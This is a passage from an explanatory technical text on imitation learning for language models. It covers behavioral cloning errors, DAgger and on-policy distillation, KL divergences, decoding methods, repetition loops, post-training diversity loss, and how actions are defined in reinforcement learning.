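Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 such graphs until the models got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the goal about as often as if they had picked a path at random, around 20 percent of the time with five paths. The models had trouble choosing the first node. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed that path correctly almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

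Their explanation is that teacher forcing reveals too much of the answer. The model can easily predict all the later nodes by looking up the next link, and once it has learned to do this, those nodes provide no more training signal. Only the first node is left to train it to trace the path backwards. That takes several steps in a row, and one wrong step makes the answer no better than a guess, so training gets no signal from partial progress.

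Two changes to the training support this explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer tokens in the input with a meaningless symbol, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. Some models then solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they couldn't fit even the training data. Training models to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the center, worked much better, and even models without pretraining could learn the task. So the networks could represent a solution, but the order of prediction made it hard to find.

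The result fits with Foster and colleagues' bound, since log |Π| is very large for a neural network, and many networks that agree on 200,000 training graphs disagree on new ones. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the task as a proposed counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction is enough to learn anything. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that the same failure happens with stories where the writer has to plan the backstory first but reveals it after the conflict. Their task also requires the model to answer immediately. If the training answers traced the path back from the goal before giving the final answer, the first node would no longer depend on a hidden chain of steps.

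### Asking the demonstrator

Roboticists have a remedy for compounding error that doesn't rely on the demonstrator's own trajectories alone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) works in rounds:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself and reaches its own states, including those that follow its mistakes.
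3. The demonstrator labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join the old ones, the learner trains on the whole collection, and the process repeats from step 2.

The learner thus gets examples of how to recover. In DAgger's guarantee, the extra cost is about uHε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner reaches, and u is the most extra cost that one mistake can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can steer back to the center within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with H. If a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as H, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically. In experiments with a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

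Foster and colleagues' results make DAgger look less necessary. They show that interaction can't improve on log-loss cloning in general when the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and uses the same weights at every step, although it can help in particular cases. In one case they constructed, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the learner can easily repair a wrong first action at the second step. A learner that can ask the demonstrator questions learns the repair and ignores the rule, whereas a learner with only recordings has to imitate the rule.

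The analogy between text and driving fails here. Pomerleau could have let his network drive and asked the person in the van how to steer at each moment, but nobody can ask the millions of people who wrote a corpus how they would continue the model's unfinished text. Many of them are dead or anonymous, and none of them saw that text when they were writing.

The corpus distribution also leaves the demonstrator's action undefined after some prefixes. It gives the probability of a token after a prefix as the probability of both together divided by the probability of the prefix, which is zero divided by zero if the writers would never have produced that prefix. A driver, by contrast, will do something in any position on the road, and an engineer can find out what. Pomerleau could even use the geometry of the road to calculate the right steering for a van that had drifted, but no such calculation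 exists for a paragraph that has gone wrong. A company can pay people to continue the model's text, but the model then imitates those people and not the writers of the corpus.

### Learning from another model

A second language model, usually a stronger one, can answer such questions because it gives a probability to every token after any prefix, including prefixes that the first model wrote. In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes a response, the other model (the teacher) computes its own probabilities at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the student trains on states that its own policy reached. Unlike a corpus, the teacher provides a probability for each token the student chose, so developers can minimize reverse KL as well as forward KL.

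If log-loss cloning is optimal, on-policy distillation should have no advantage over supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's texts. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that distillation often does better in practice. One possible explanation is misspecification, since the student may be too small to represent the teacher, but distillation also helps when the two have the same architecture. The paper therefore proposes another explanation, that the demonstrator makes mistakes.

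In their model, the goal is to match a clean demonstrator, but the learner has access only to a noisy version. At each step, the noisy demonstrator follows the clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The probability that a demonstration of H tokens is free of noise is therefore (1 − η)^H, the same expression as in the 37 percent argument, but applied to the demonstrator's errors. If η is 0.01 and the text has 1,000 tokens, only about one demonstration in 23,000 is free of noise. Because a noisy action may lead to states that the clean demonstrator would never visit, the demonstrations may contain almost no information about what to do late in a clean text.

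A learner that interacts with the demonstrator can avoid this problem, because it chooses its own actions and can get to the late clean states by itself. There it asks the noisy demonstrator what to do, and each answer is still right about 99 percent of the time. Sriraman and colleagues measure how much the noise can magnify the error in each setting. Leaving out a term that is the same in both, the factor is (1 − η)^−(H+2) for recordings and (1 − η)^−2 for interaction, under a condition on the noise that always holds for deterministic policies. For η = 0.01 this gives:

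| Length H | Factor with recordings only | Factor with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | about 24,000 | 1.02 |

They prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only recordings can avoid the exponential growth in the middle column, even if the learner is given the exact noise distribution. With interaction, their algorithm NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) needs a number of rounds that grows no faster than H², even without the condition on the noise.

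Sriraman and colleagues also compared a practical version of NAIL with fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation. In standard distillation, the student draws its tokens at random. In NAIL, it always takes its most probable token, so random draws don't lead it into errors while the teacher's answers are noisy. One test was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, with the intermediate steps written out. With a clean teacher, most methods worked, and fine-tuning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts. Sriraman and colleagues then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with probability 0.2, and once one token was corrupted, they corrupted all the later ones too. NAIL still reached perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning and standard distillation learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the teacher.

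The other test used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 as the student and a 1-billion-parameter version as the teacher. The clean teacher solved 59.89 percent of the problems. Even without added noise, all the on-policy methods did much better than fine-tuning, possibly because of misspecification, since the student is much smaller than the teacher. The researchers then made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, until it solved none of the problems. Only the version of NAIL that minimizes reverse KL still learned anything. The experiment shows that NAIL can tolerate extreme noise, but few developers would use so poor a teacher, and the result doesn't show how much NAIL would help with an ordinary one.

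Sriraman and colleagues give typos and small inconsistencies in human text as examples of noise. In ordinary cloning, typos are part of the corpus distribution, and a perfect clone makes them as often as people do. To treat them as noise, a learner needs to know what the clean text would have been, which demonstrations alone can't always show. If a writer uses an odd spelling one time in ten, the learner can't tell from the counts whether it is a mistake or a habit. When the noise is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues therefore also assume that the clean demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and that the noise is rare enough and spread thinly enough over the other actions that the clean action remains the most common one.

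## Why can a faithful clone write badly?

A language model can have a low log-loss on human text and still write text that no person would write. Log-loss depends only on the probability the model gives to what people wrote, so other text affects it only by taking probability away from what they wrote. Developers must also choose how to generate text from the model's probabilities, and the two most obvious ways, sampling at random and searching for the most probable text, can both produce bad text.

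### Missing real text and inventing junk

Minimizing log-loss minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(data ‖ model). Suppose people write text A and text B equally often, and one text in a thousand in the corpus is a string of junk from a corrupted file. The table compares two imperfect models of this corpus, with divergences in nats (natural-log units).

| | A | B | Junk | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
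|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | | |
| Model 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.46 |
| Model 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Maximum likelihood selects model 1, although 30 percent of what it writes is junk. Model 2 almost never writes junk, but it writes A nearly every time.

Junk adds only 0.36 nats to model 1's loss on each real text, because it lowers the probabilities of A and B from about 0.5 to 0.35. Model 2 gives B one fiftieth of its true probability, which adds 3.9 nats to its loss whenever the real text is B, or half the time. If it gave B no probability at all, its loss would be infinite. Model 1 could write junk 80 percent of the time, with the rest split evenly between A and B, and its forward KL would still be lower than model 2's.

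Reverse KL averages over what the model writes, so the junk now counts in full. Model 1 produces it 300 times too often, which adds 1.71 nats. Leaving out B adds almost nothing to Model 2's reverse KL, because the model hardly ever writes B. Researchers call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

The choice between the two divergences matters because real models have limited capacity and imperfect training, and the objective determines which errors remain. If a model could match the corpus exactly, both divergences would be zero.

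### Sampling and searching

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared ways of generating text with GPT-2 Large, a strong model at the time with about 760 million parameters. They gave it openings of up to 40 tokens from web pages it hadn't trained on, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method.

For each method they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. They also counted the passages that ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

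| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |

Text from plain sampling rarely looped but was often incoherent. Given a sentence about whales stranded on the Australian coast, GPT-2 wrote that an airport had swept seabirds into the sea, and it invented an animal called the "umidauda". If GPT-2 were a perfect clone, its samples would on average be as probable under the model as human text. They were much less probable, so GPT-2's distribution didn't match the human one.

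Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability but together have too much. Training does little to correct this. If a model puts 1 percent of its probability on nonsense after every prefix, its log-loss rises by only 0.01 per token, compared with GPT-2 Large's average loss of about 2.5 on human text. Yet 87 percent of the model's 200-token samples would contain at least one nonsense token, and each one makes the prefix worse for the tokens that follow. In Kang and colleagues' test, newer pretrained models showed almost no such gap, so it may have shrunk since GPT-2.

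Greedy decoding and beam search are methods for finding high-probability text. At each step, beam search extends several partial texts and keeps the most probable results. Both methods produced text that was far more probable than human writing, and much of it was repetitive. In one example, beam search produced the name of a Mexican university over and over.

Even a perfect clone can write badly if we always choose its most probable text. Suppose somebody keeps a weather diary in a place where each day has a 60 percent chance of being dry and a 40 percent chance of being wet, independently of other days. The most probable 100-day diary has "dry" for every day, because changing any entry to "wet" makes it less probable. But that diary would occur only about once in 10²² times, and real diaries contain both words. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human language isn't the most probable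 text either, because people avoid stating the obvious. They doubt that larger models trained with the same objective would solve the problem.

The most probable text can be bad even in translation, which leaves a writer much less freedom. Systems usually translate with beam search, which may miss the most probable translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found it with certainty by discarding any partial translation whose probability had fallen below that of the most probable complete one found so far. This works because every added token lowers the probability of a text, so a discarded translation could never have caught up.

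They ran this exact search on 2,169 English sentences, using a system that translated into German. For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only an end-of-text marker. The BLEU score, which measures how similar the output is to a human translation, was 30.3 with a beam of 10 and 2.1 with exact search. The beam missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of the sentences, and these errors kept it from returning the empty translations. A larger and stronger system still gave its highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

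Suppose the system gives each token of a good 30-token translation a probability of 0.6. The whole translation has a probability of about 2 in 10 million, so an empty translation with a probability of one in a million is more probable. Human translators practically never leave a translation empty, so here, unlike in the weather diary, the model itself is wrong. But log-loss barely penalizes this error, because the empty translation takes only a millionth of the probability away from the real ones.

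Even when Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, exact search often produced ones that were far too short. Dividing the log-probability by the length fixed this, but exact search still didn't beat ordinary beam search. They concluded that such a translation system needs the right number of search errors, and they found this conclusion very unsatisfactory.

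### Cutting off the tail

The usual remedy is to remove unlikely tokens at each step, rescale the remaining probabilities so they add up to one, then sample. The methods differ in how they choose which tokens to remove. Suppose that after "For her birthday she wanted a", a model gives "bike" a probability of 0.40, "dog" 0.20, "book" 0.15 and "kite" 0.10. Ten other sensible presents have 0.01 each, and 500 words that make no sense have 0.0001 each.

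| Method | Rule | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | The k most probable tokens | All 14 presents and 26 nonsense words |
| Nucleus (top-p), p = 0.95 | The smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches p | All 14 presents |
| Min-p, 0.1 | Tokens with at least 0.1 times the probability of the top token | bike, dog, book, kite |
| Typical, 0.4 | Tokens whose −log p is closest to the average for this prefix, until their total reaches 0.4 | kite, book, dog |

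Typical sampling can leave out even the most probable token. It is based on the idea that people usually choose words that carry about the expected amount of information for that point in the text, and the most probable token may carry less.

A fixed k is too large after some prefixes and too small after others, where hundreds of words would fit. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which varies the number of candidate tokens with the prefix. Its text had a perplexity of 13.13, the closest to that of human text among the methods they tested, and 0.36 percent of its passages ended in a loop. They also scored the methods by combining the model's probabilities with human judgments of how typical a text seems. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94, and plain sampling scored 0.67.

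To use this score, they had to mix the model's full distribution back in with a weight of 0.1. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of exactly zero, so the truncated methods would otherwise have scored almost zero, although people preferred their text. Measured by log-loss, a model with nucleus sampling is a very poor clone, because a single word in a human text that falls outside the nucleus makes its loss infinite.

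*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why truncation helps. It proves that dropping tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero, though not that the text will be good. For example, if none of a model's probabilities is wrong by more than 0.001, a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.002 must sometimes occur in real text.

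Another common setting is the temperature, a number by which the system divides the logarithms of the probabilities before rescaling. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the likely tokens, and sampling turns into greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. High temperatures give unlikely tokens more probability, and *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) reported that min-p had its clearest advantage over nucleus sampling at these settings. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reanalyzed the evidence and found that min-p improved neither quality nor diversity over the common methods. In most of the original comparisons, the differences were within the margin of error.

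### Penalizing repetition during training

Truncation doesn't change the model, so Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the training objective instead. Their loss for the token at position t is

−log p(x_t) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over a set of unwanted tokens c,

where x_t is the writer's token and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first part is ordinary log-loss. The second part is large if an unwanted token has a high probability, with a penalty of 0.92 at p = 0.6 and 0.11 at p = 0.1 (for α = 1). The unwanted tokens are all those that have already occurred in the text, except the one that the writer used next.

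In the human text, 49 percent of words had already occurred among the previous 128 words, so the penalty also affects reasonable repetitions. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) adds that the penalty can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens. This can happen because, in Welleck and colleagues' equations with α = 1, when an unwanted token has a probability above one half, the update pushes up every other token, whether or not it fits the text.

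In one variant, the model continues a text, and training penalizes every token in the continuation that belongs to a repeated phrase. Like DAgger, this trains the model in states that its own policy reached, but an automatic rule replaces the demonstrator.

Welleck and colleagues tested both versions on a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They used greedy decoding and counted the four-word phrases that repeated an earlier one.

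| Training | Repeated four-word phrases |
|---|---|
| Log-loss only | 44.2% |
| With penalty on earlier tokens | 28.3% |
| With both penalties | 5.8% |
| Human text | 0.6% |

The model's perplexity on human text rose only from 25.64 to 26.72. When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the continuations of the model with both penalties 82 percent of the time. They preferred it to the ordinary model with nucleus sampling 59 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers chose it 83 percent of the time. Two models can therefore have almost the same log-loss but write very differently.

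### Why models get stuck in loops

Researchers still disagree about the cause of loops. Holtzman and colleagues pointed to the nature of human language, and also found a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. The effect appeared for most phrases they tested, even random ones. Welleck and colleagues considered the log-loss objective the main cause, because loops became rarer when they added a penalty on repetition to it. This is weak evidence, since such a penalty would reduce loops whatever caused them.

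*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two network components involved in repetition. "Repetition neurons" in the middle layers tend to respond to repeated patterns, while those in the top layers drive the copying. "Induction heads" look for an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and raise the probability of whatever came next there. One theory is that loops occur when induction heads dominate the output. Induction heads are hard to remove safely because models also use them to learn from examples in the prompt, as *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. These studies explain how a loop continues better than why it starts, and *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) describes the cause as not fully understood.

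Current models still loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, on problems from a high-school math contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen did so in 76 percent of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37 percent. Most models also looped more on hard problems. Several instruction-tuned models that don't write long chains of reasoning looped very little.

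One comparison suggests that errors in learning are an important cause of looping. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent. A perfect clone would loop no more often than QwQ-32B. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

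Pipis and colleagues then reproduced the problem with Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs, in which a model has to find which of five paths leads from a center to a goal. They changed the training texts so that, at each node, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump is easy to learn, but the right path is hard to learn. A model that can't tell the five paths apart minimizes its log-loss by giving each a probability of 0.7/5, or 0.14.

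The jump back is now the most probable single move, at 0.30, although the training walks went forward 70 percent of the time. Greedy decoding therefore keeps returning to the start. It reached the goal in 5 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for choosing a path at random. Sampling broke the loop but still picked a path at random, so it succeeded about as often as chance. Like model 1, this model spreads its probability across the paths, which causes the loop under greedy decoding and the wrong choices under sampling.

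Loops also appeared when the training walks chose each path with equal probability until they found the goal. The model learned probabilities close to the correct one fifth for each path, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same one or two paths. Greedy decoding solved 44 percent of the graphs, while sampling solved about 99 percent. When the training walks slightly favored untried paths, greedy decoding solved all the graphs.

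A few looping texts in the corpus can also make a loop very hard to leave. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with one that only goes back and forth between the start and the center. Once the model started looping, its probability of going back rose towards 1. The mixture formula predicts this. An ordinary walk completes such a cycle with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so after five cycles the weight of the looping walks rises from 0.001 to 0.71. A perfect clone would also continue the loop, because in this corpus a text that has looped that often will probably keep looping.

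Raising the temperature removes most loops but doesn't correct what the model has learned. At temperatures where the small reasoning models no longer looped, their responses were still longer than their teachers'.

### Training that covers less

Developers can also use an objective that doesn't push the model to cover everything, such as the reverse KL used in on-policy distillation. It penalizes the student heavily for writing text to which the teacher assigns very low probability, but very little for leaving out one of the teacher's good answers. A student too small to copy everything therefore tends to reproduce part of the teacher's behavior well and leave out the rest, as model 2 does.

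Reverse KL also appears in reinforcement learning. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. In the form that Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use, training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base model),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best possible policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results. Suppose that model 1 is the base model and that A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0.9 and junk earns 0.

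| β | A | B | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | about 0 |

Training first removes the junk and then, with a weaker penalty, also removes B, which is almost as good as A. Dierking and colleagues note that a slight majority of raters preferring A can create this small gap in reward.

Recent measurements confirm that models write less varied text after these later stages. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". The instruction-tuned models wrote much less varied stories than their base models. With most ways of prompting, larger tuned models also wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, even though larger models looped less in Pipis and colleagues' tests.

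Reinforcement learning isn't always the cause when a model's responses become less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, through three training sequences. It measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

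| Training sequence | Diversity left after SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | | | 93% |

The largest drop in diversity in the table comes from supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes forward KL. The Think model was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning texts from two other models, and a faithful clone of two narrow demonstrators will also be narrow. Instruct, which was fine-tuned from that model on more varied sources, recovered some of the lost diversity. This suggests that the choice of data matters at least as much as the objective, although the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

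The loss of diversity is partly an improvement, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer kinds of wrong answers. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among the correct responses alone. On a set of short programming tasks, 38 percent of the drop remained, compared with 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models lost 63 percent of their diversity, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of its diversity in creative writing but won only about half of the comparisons, probably because its rewards had nothing to do with stories.

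Post-training may reduce more than variety. Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions to train three models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when the prompt explicitly asked for it. This was mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view, and further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RL from human feedback all had this effect. Real post-training combines many goals, so the experiment shows what one-sided training can do but doesn't measure how much such training has affected models in use.

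### Actions that the data never showed

Maximum likelihood covers everything in the training data, but a demonstrator may do things that the data don't contain. Suppose a driver turns right at a certain fork 10 percent of the time. There is a 59 percent chance that five recordings of the driver at that fork include no right turn. In that case, a clone that copies the recorded frequencies will never turn right.

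*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters for reinforcement learning. Training on a model's own attempts can only reinforce actions that the model sometimes tries, so it can't teach this clone to turn right, even if that is the better choice. Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere would make the clone try turning right, but it would also cause mistakes at forks where the recordings already show clearly what to do.

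Their method spreads probability only where the data leave the demonstrator's behavior uncertain. If T recordings pass through a state and the demonstrator takes action a in T(a) of them, ordinary cloning gives the action a probability of T(a)/T. With A possible actions, and with all policies equally plausible beforehand, the average over policies that could have produced the data gives

(T(a) + 1) / (T + A).

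After five left turns with two possible directions, this distribution gives turning right a probability of 1/7. After 500 left turns, the probability would be 1/502. Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a small share of this distribution into the ordinary clone and prove that the mixture has the same guarantee on average reward as the clone alone.

Robot movements don't come from a short list of options, so for robots the researchers trained several predictors on resampled versions of the data and added more noise to the recorded actions where the predictors disagreed. Across 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the new method succeeded in 23.5 percent of attempts and ordinary cloning in 22.2 percent. The researchers then trained a second network on 1,000 practice runs to choose the best of several proposed actions, which raised the new method's success rate to 55.1 percent and ordinary cloning's to 33.1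 percent. With 100 practice runs, a real robot arm picked up a banana in 16 of 20 attempts using the new method and 10 of 20 using ordinary cloning.

Wagenmaker and colleagues didn't test the method on language models, and the counting formula wouldn't transfer directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and five recordings in which the writer used the same token, it would give 99.98 percent of the probability to tokens that the writer never used. The mixing weight would reduce this to about 3 in 100,000, but nearly all of that would still go to nonsensical tokens.

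Language models also generalize from similar prefixes, and their output layer gives every token a nonzero probability. A rare but good continuation may still be so improbable that the model never samples it. Truncating the distribution helps keep low-quality text from readers, but if developers also truncate it when sampling attempts for reinforcement learning, the probability of the better continuation can drop to zero, so the model never tries it.

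## What counts as an action when someone writes?

Pomerleau's network took one action for each camera image, a steering direction. Text has no such obvious unit. Foster et al. and Rohatgi et al. counted each token as an action, but a developer could also count a whole response, or each reply in a conversation. The choice doesn't affect next-token training, because every unit gives the same loss, but it can determine whether reinforcement learning works. People don't write in any of these units, since they plan, delete and rearrange before anyone reads the result.

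### Three ways to divide up a conversation

WebShop is a simulated online store for testing language models as agents, which carry out a task over several steps. A customer describes a product, and the model searches, clicks and buys. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette et al., 2024) gives the example command "search[queen-sized bed, black]". This command is one action if each turn counts as an action, but if each token does, "search", "[" and "queen" are only the first three.

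When a model answers a question and nobody replies, the developer can also treat the complete response as the only action in the episode.

| | Each token | The whole response | Each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far | The prompt | The conversation so far, including the latest message or tool output |
| Action | The next token | The complete response | The model's complete reply |
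| Transition | The token joins the prefix | The episode ends | The user or tool reacts, and the reaction joins the conversation |
| Horizon | Number of tokens | 1 | Number of turns |

The middle column describes a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward.

All three formulations can use the same network, but their horizons can differ greatly. In a chat with ten replies of 100 tokens each, the horizon is 1,000 if tokens are the actions and 10 if turns are. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that token-level transitions also stop being deterministic once somebody else takes a turn. For example, when the model adds "]" to its search command, the store's answer is added to the prefix, and the model can't predict that answer with certainty.

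### When the choice makes no difference

Suppose a tourist asks how far away the station is, and the right answer is "Two miles". A model starts with "Two" or "Ten", each with probability 0.5. After "Two", it continues with "miles" (0.8) or "pints" (0.2).

As with "Dogs bark.", the token losses add up to the loss on the whole response, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and a log-loss of 0.92. Treating either the token or the whole response as the action therefore leads to the same training steps, unless the developer weights the tokens differently, for example by first averaging the loss within each text, which gives tokens in short texts more weight.

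The error bounds for cloning adjust in the same way. Suppose a clone makes a mistake at one token in 1,000 and writes responses of 100 tokens. If each token is an action, Ross and Bagnell's bound H²ε allows an extra loss of 100² × 0.001 = 10 out of a possible 100, or 10 percent. If the whole response is one action, H is 1 and ε is the chance of a mistake anywhere in the response, which is at most 0.1. The bound is then 0.1 out of a possible 1, which is also 10 percent.

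The simplest form of reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the unit either, if the only reward comes at the end. The method, called REINFORCE, samples a response y to a prompt x, obtains its reward R, and changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where b is a baseline, such as the average reward, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. The log-probability of the response is a sum over its tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out, so the gradient is a sum too. Treating the response as one action is therefore the same as treating each token as an action and giving all of them the credit R − b.

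In the example, let the reward be 1 for "Two miles" and 0 for anything else. The average reward, 0.4, is the baseline, so "Two miles" gets a credit of 0.6. Let θ₁ be the log-odds of "Two" over "Ten", and θ₂ the log-odds of "miles" over "pints". The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its parameter is one minus the token's probability, which is 0.5 for "Two" and 0.2 for "miles". REINFORCE therefore changes θ₁ by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and θ₂ by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, whichever unit the developer treats as the action.

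### Dividing the credit among tokens

The two formulations differ when different tokens get different credit. If the model answers "Two pints", only the second token is wrong, but the reward is below the baseline, so REINFORCE makes both tokens less likely.

A developer can avoid this with a critic, a second network that estimates the expected final reward after each prefix. An exact critic would give 0.4 after the prompt, 0.8 after "Two" and 0 after "Ten". The first token's credit is the change in the estimate, so "Two" gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 whatever comes next.

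| Response | How often | Change to θ₁ with one credit for the response | Change to θ₁ with an exact critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two miles | 40% | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Two pints | 10% | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Ten (and anything) | 50% | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Average | | +0.20 | +0.20 |

On average, the two methods make the same change. The critic removes the noise, but in practice it is a neural network that makes errors. If it wrongly estimated 0.3 after "Two" and 0.5 after "Ten", every update would change θ₁ by −0.05, and the model would learn the wrong answer. Developers balance noise against such errors with a setting called λ. At λ = 0, a token's credit is the change in the critic's estimate. At λ = 1, it is the response's actual reward minus the critic's estimate before the token.

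Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that language models don't need this machinery when a reward model fitted to human preferences scores only complete responses. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters (Pythia and Llama) to write summaries and hold dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs with reference texts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

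| Method | Action | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1 | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 4 samples | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard method, combines a critic with a limit on the size of each update. The second and third rows differ mainly in the unit of action, and the gap between them is only 0.3 to 3.0 points. Setting λ to 1 and removing the limit on updates eliminates most of PPO's deficit. RLOO's advantage comes from a better baseline, which for each response is the average reward of the other three responses to the same prompt.

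Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the result to the model's starting point. After pretraining, only a few tokens have much probability at each step, so the noise is small and the errors a critic introduces outweigh the noise it removes. Their evidence is limited because no people judged the texts. The Llama model trained with PPO also wrote replies averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, so that PPO run may have gone badly.

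### How far one update may move the policy

Sampling responses is slow, so developers often train several times on responses from a slightly older version of the model. To correct for the difference, they multiply the credit by a ratio, the new probability divided by the old one. PPO also clips the ratio, typically to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving it further doesn't improve the training objective.

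Suppose an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 1 percent more likely. Each token's ratio is 1.01, well inside the limits, but the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. The usual token-level objective replaces this product with one plus the sum of the changes, which is 11. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) derives this as a first-order approximation, which is good only while the new policy stays close to the old one. For two tokens it is almost exact (1.02 instead of 1.0201). *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the token-level objective has exactly the right gradient at the old policy, so the error comes entirely from moving away from that policy.

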